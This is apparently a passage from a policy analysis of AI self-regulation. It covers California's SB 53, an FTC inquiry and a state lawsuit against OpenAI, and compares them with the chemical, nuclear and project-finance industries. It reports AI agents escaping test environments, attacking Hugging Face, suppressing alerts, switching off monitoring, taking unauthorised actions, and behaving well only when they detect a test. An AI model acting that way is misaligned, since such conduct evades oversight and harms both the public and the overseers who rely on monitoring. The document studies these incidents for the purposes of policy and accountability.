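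Securities law became more relevant when Anthropic listed its shares in November. Investors who buy shares under a prospectus containing an important false statement can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's prospectus described a safeguard that did not exist, the company could owe damages once the truth came out and the share price fell. The prospectus's 93 pages of warnings would make such a claim harder to win. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to other people the safeguard would have protected.

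SB 53 is the only law in the table that makes a safety framework itself a legal duty. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

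Developers can write undemanding plans to comply with SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had supported SB 53, and its lawyers may simply have wanted to limit its liability. But other developers could do the same and keep their more ambitious promises out of the law's reach.

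SB 53 also allows developers to revise their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification need not list what changed, and proposes that developers should have to name every altered commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would take very little effort, because a marked-up copy of the old text would supply most of the information. Customers and legislators could then react sooner when a company weakens its framework, though the requirement would not stop the company from doing so.

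The maximum fine is too small to deter the largest companies on its own. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes. A court could find many violations, and a company might lose customers after a public finding, but no court is known to have penalised a developer under the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex.

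New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office could then compare the versions and ask a company why it had removed a commitment.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC is investigating several AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. By early December, there was no known public accusation against any of the companies.

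An inquiry could still be useful, because the FTC can demand internal documents that were unavailable to the scoring studies and that no watchdog can get. The agency could then compare a company's private test results with its public statements. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that works with the companies on the White House accord. He may be reluctant to accuse a signatory of deception while the administration presents the accord as a success.

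### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the public, and that it violated the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta based the claims he announced on these older, general laws, although SB 53 was already in force when the attack happened.

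According to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested these allegations.

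OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Pointing to other labs with the same problem is a weak defence against the deception claim. If OpenAI told customers that its experiments were under constant oversight, the claim depends on whether that was true. The defence is stronger against the nuisance claim, where a judge may ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised actions during tests, which suggests that even a developer with a better reputation could not prevent them entirely.

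Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that it seeks $2,500 for each violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. It would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if each of the 80 incidents counted once, but $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers counted.

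A court order could matter more than the money, because OpenAI would need the court's permission to drop its testing rules. The safeguards it adopted voluntarily after July would become legally binding, at least while the order lasted.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A judge can compel a fuller answer, so the case may reveal facts about the other incidents that OpenAI has not published.

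The suit could also make companies more secretive. Associated Press reports that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A lab that sees a competitor's disclosure quoted in a complaint may publish less about its own failures. A legal duty to report such failures would reduce this problem, because companies could also be penalised for not reporting them. California's existing reporting duty covers only critical incidents.

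## How did self-regulation work in other industries?

Other industries wrote their own safety rules long before AI developers did. After the Bhopal disaster, US chemical manufacturers started a programme whose members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Nuclear power companies had better results after the Three Mile Island accident, but a federal regulator could shut their plants. Banks wrote environmental conditions into loans for dams, mines and pipelines, which is closer to what AI investors could do.

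### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless firms damaged the reputations of careful ones too. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, launched the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

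The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies should work on but not how much they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and although the association could expel members that ignored the codes, it had never done so.

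*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked. US factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, so King and Lenox had figures for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how small a spill triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then calculated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

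The firms that joined polluted more than expected for their size and business, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this was a weak test because few firms had joined or left. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did no good. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have reported large reductions even if the programme had contributed nothing.

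Dirty firms may have joined because they needed help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias by finding reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being compared. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme too. But that pressure does not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. Using data up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

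The exact figure deserves little weight. Most estimates in an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, showed no difference, and a few showed a 7–9% increase in pollution intensity. The method would also give misleading results if Dow took the cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

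The results were different for accidents, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* says cost the US chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The paper's main estimate is that membership in the industry's self-regulation programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction, though another method gave only 0.66. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so companies had more reason to follow the advice on explosions even if nobody checked. AI developers similarly have their own reasons to fix a jailbreak, but they lose customers if they delay a model.

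### What outside certification added

King and Lenox suggested that "informed outsiders" should check and punish members. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced outside verification for a security programme, as it told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to get third-party certification.

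*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. A likely explanation for the results is that the certifiers examined how a company managed its pollution, and a well-run company can still set itself easy targets. The auditors under the White House accord could have the same problem, because each AI company decides what its controls should achieve.

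The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2025). These figures cover only members, so they do not show whether membership caused the fall.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

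A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. One more accident might have closed every reactor, because the country could get its electricity from other fuels. A utility's chief executive told his peers, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this remark.

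Inspection teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) include experienced staff on loan from other plants. They assess workers' knowledge, equipment, procedures and management, then brief the chief executive in front of the company's managers. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) counts more than 1,200 such reviews in INPO's first three decades, an average of over 16 per plant.

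Each plant gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. One chief executive told Rees in an interview that the institute's president showed everyone's grades, by company name, at a private meeting of all the chief executives. Those with a 1 received a plaque, while those with a 4 or 5 had to sit through a discussion of their problems, which the executive called "management by embarrassment".

INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that the wording was very tactful, because chief executives worried about harsh reports circulating. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its former head James Ellis says that discussions became more candid. This supports the AI developers' claim that engineers speak more freely in private. But keeping the reports private also meant that people living near a badly run plant could not learn its grade.

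### What happened at Peach Bottom

Taylor and Wolak use the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show that INPO could discipline a stubborn member. After repeated bad inspections, a panel of industry executives criticised senior management so harshly that the company's board made the top managers retire early. Their replacements carried out INPO's reforms.

The order of events is less flattering to INPO. A letter from its president, which Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shows that in December 1984 inspectors warned the company's chief executive about declining performance. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. After more private warnings, the grade improved only to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO formed the panel the following month,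 at the company's request.

So embarrassment had failed for more than two years before the regulator acted. At least one witness in the company's later investigation described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. Nearly all of that went to repairs and buying electricity elsewhere. Like the brokers that FINRA supervises, plant owners feared losing permission to operate more than they feared a fine.

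### Insurance and the regulator

Nuclear companies also have money at stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must help pay if the damages from an accident at another owner's plant exceed that plant's insurance. Ellis lists insurance rates among the pressures that make members act on inspections. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which, if true, leaves plants little choice but to join.

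Rees called the NRC, which backs up this system, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A member that ignored its peers therefore risked action by the NRC.

Nuclear plants improved. They ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers, tougher federal oversight and new pricing rules that rewarded owners for keeping plants running.

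Some critics think the nuclear industry gained too much influence over its regulator. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety questions without requiring any change. Some of those closures may have been justified, but a respected private inspector gives officials an excuse to do less.

### Conditions in bank loans

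In 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a set of rules for lending to large projects. They based the rules on the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. More than 100 institutions later joined.

Suppose a company wants to borrow $500 million to build a dam. The bank first rates the project A, B or C according to how much harm it could do. For an A project, the borrower must study the likely damage, consult the people affected and write a plan to limit the harm, and an independent expert reviews the plan. The bank then writes the plan into the loan contract as a covenant, a promise the borrower must keep for as long as the loan lasts, and requires regular reports. If the borrower breaks the covenant and does not fix the problem within an agreed period, the bank can declare a default and demand its money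 back.

The covenant turns a voluntary policy into a duty that a court can enforce, but only against the borrower. The principles give villagers below the dam no right to sue, and a bank that chooses not to enforce the covenant breaks no law. The bank has the most power before it makes the loan, because once it has lent $400 million, a default may hurt it as much as the borrower.

Evidence on the effects of the Equator Principles is thinner than for chemicals because no public inventory tracks the harm from each financed project. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that adopted the principles were larger and had better social and environmental policies than non-adopters. Banks that already had such policies may simply have found it easier to join. *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights* (Wright, 2012) found that banks applied the principles unevenly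 and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge their compliance.

Most of the banks that financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline had signed the Equator Principles, which at the time let them rely on local law for projects in the United States. After large protests by the Standing Rock Sioux and their supporters, ING, DNB and BNP Paribas sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but the pipeline still opened that June. Banks can also leave the principles easily, and four of the largest US banks did so in 2024, including Citigroup, a founding member.

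An investor in an AI developer could ask for a similar covenant. A dam builder usually depends on one group of lenders, but a leading AI developer can choose among many eager investors, so it would accept a strict covenant only if most of them asked for the same one.

### Does the threat of a law help?

A company may accept a costly voluntary standard because the standard could avert a law that would cost more. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) analyses this bargain. Suppose a law would cost an AI developer $100 million a year, and Congress has a 40% chance of passing it. The law's expected cost is $40 million a year. If a voluntary standard would remove the threat entirely, the developer gains by accepting it as long as it costs less than that. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, the limit falls to $10 million a year. Voluntary promises should therefore weaken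 when a law becomes less likely.

The public then gets weaker rules than the law would have imposed. In this example, the companies would spend at most $40 million on precautions instead of $100 million, and if they bargain well, they may spend only $15 million. But the law might never have passed, and companies usually take the cheapest precautions first. If $40 million buys 60% of the protection the law would provide, the public is better off with a certain 60% than with a 40% chance of all of it. If the companies settle on $15 million and that buys only 30%, the public would have been better off with the 40% chance that Congress would pass the law.

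A threat against a whole industry also encourages free riding. Suppose six developers each spend $30 million on the standard, a law would cost each of them $100 million, and the chance of a law rises from zero to 10% if one developer stops. That developer saves $30 million and adds only $10 million to its expected costs. Some firms may still stay, because once enough have left, the next departure could raise the chance of a law by more than 30 percentage points. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical paper by Dawson and Segerson that reaches a similar result, in which a critical number of firms sustain a scheme while others free-ride.

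Some evidence suggests that companies regulate themselves more when they face a threat of stricter regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that companies reduced toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members. Membership served as a measure of how likely stricter regulation was, but places with more members may also have had more customers who cared about pollution. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of King's later work, reports his conclusion that effective programmes rely on both impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaigners.

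Yet Responsible Care also operated under the threat of regulation. In King and Lenox's explanation, chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which their association could improve without reducing pollution. A threat of regulation improves conduct only if officials can tell better conduct from a better reputation. AI developers spend heavily on elections and publicity, so they too can make a law less likely without improving their conduct.

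### How similar is AI?

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Project loans | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No | Yes, and all of them joined | Few at first, over 100 later | Yes, but the coalitions leave some out |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Weak, since campaigners single out banks | Partial |
| Agreed measures of safety | Toxic emissions | Unplanned shutdowns and inspection grades | Standards for planning, little on results | None that all developers accept |
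| Existing regulator | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes | Yes, with power to close plants | Depends on the country | No federal licensing, some state duties |

Because there are so few frontier developers, a private meeting of their chief executives could work much as INPO's did. An executive whose company had the worst grade would have to explain it to rivals he or she knows personally. But INPO's meetings included every American company whose accident could have ruined the others. A meeting of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave out Chinese developers and many makers of open models.

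AI developers only partly share a reputation. OpenAI's accident in July increased pressure on the whole industry, but a customer who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to Anthropic. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had regulated prices and their own territories, so they gained little when another utility lost public trust and could share their methods freely. Taylor and Wolak warned that this was changing as plants began to sell into competitive markets. In 2011 the price of electricity in Texas briefly reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15, which gave owners a strong reason to keep a reactor running despite doubts about its safety. AI developers have faced similar commercial pressure from the start.

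Taylor and Wolak also point out that banks never feared, as nuclear operators did, that their whole industry would be shut down, because people consider finance essential. AI may be moving in the same direction. The more businesses depend on it, the less a developer needs to worry that a rival's accident will end the industry.

Safety is harder to measure in AI than in chemicals or nuclear power. Regulators can count pounds of arsenic or unplanned shutdowns, but a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. INPO could draw on decades of experience with reactors, whereas AI developers still disagree about whether perplexity is a useful measure. Developers could start by comparing simpler measures, such as how often agents escape from test environments and how quickly staff notice.

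The lack of a regulator is probably the largest difference. The US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls and had no inspectors of its own inside the company. When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to the same Claims Journal report.
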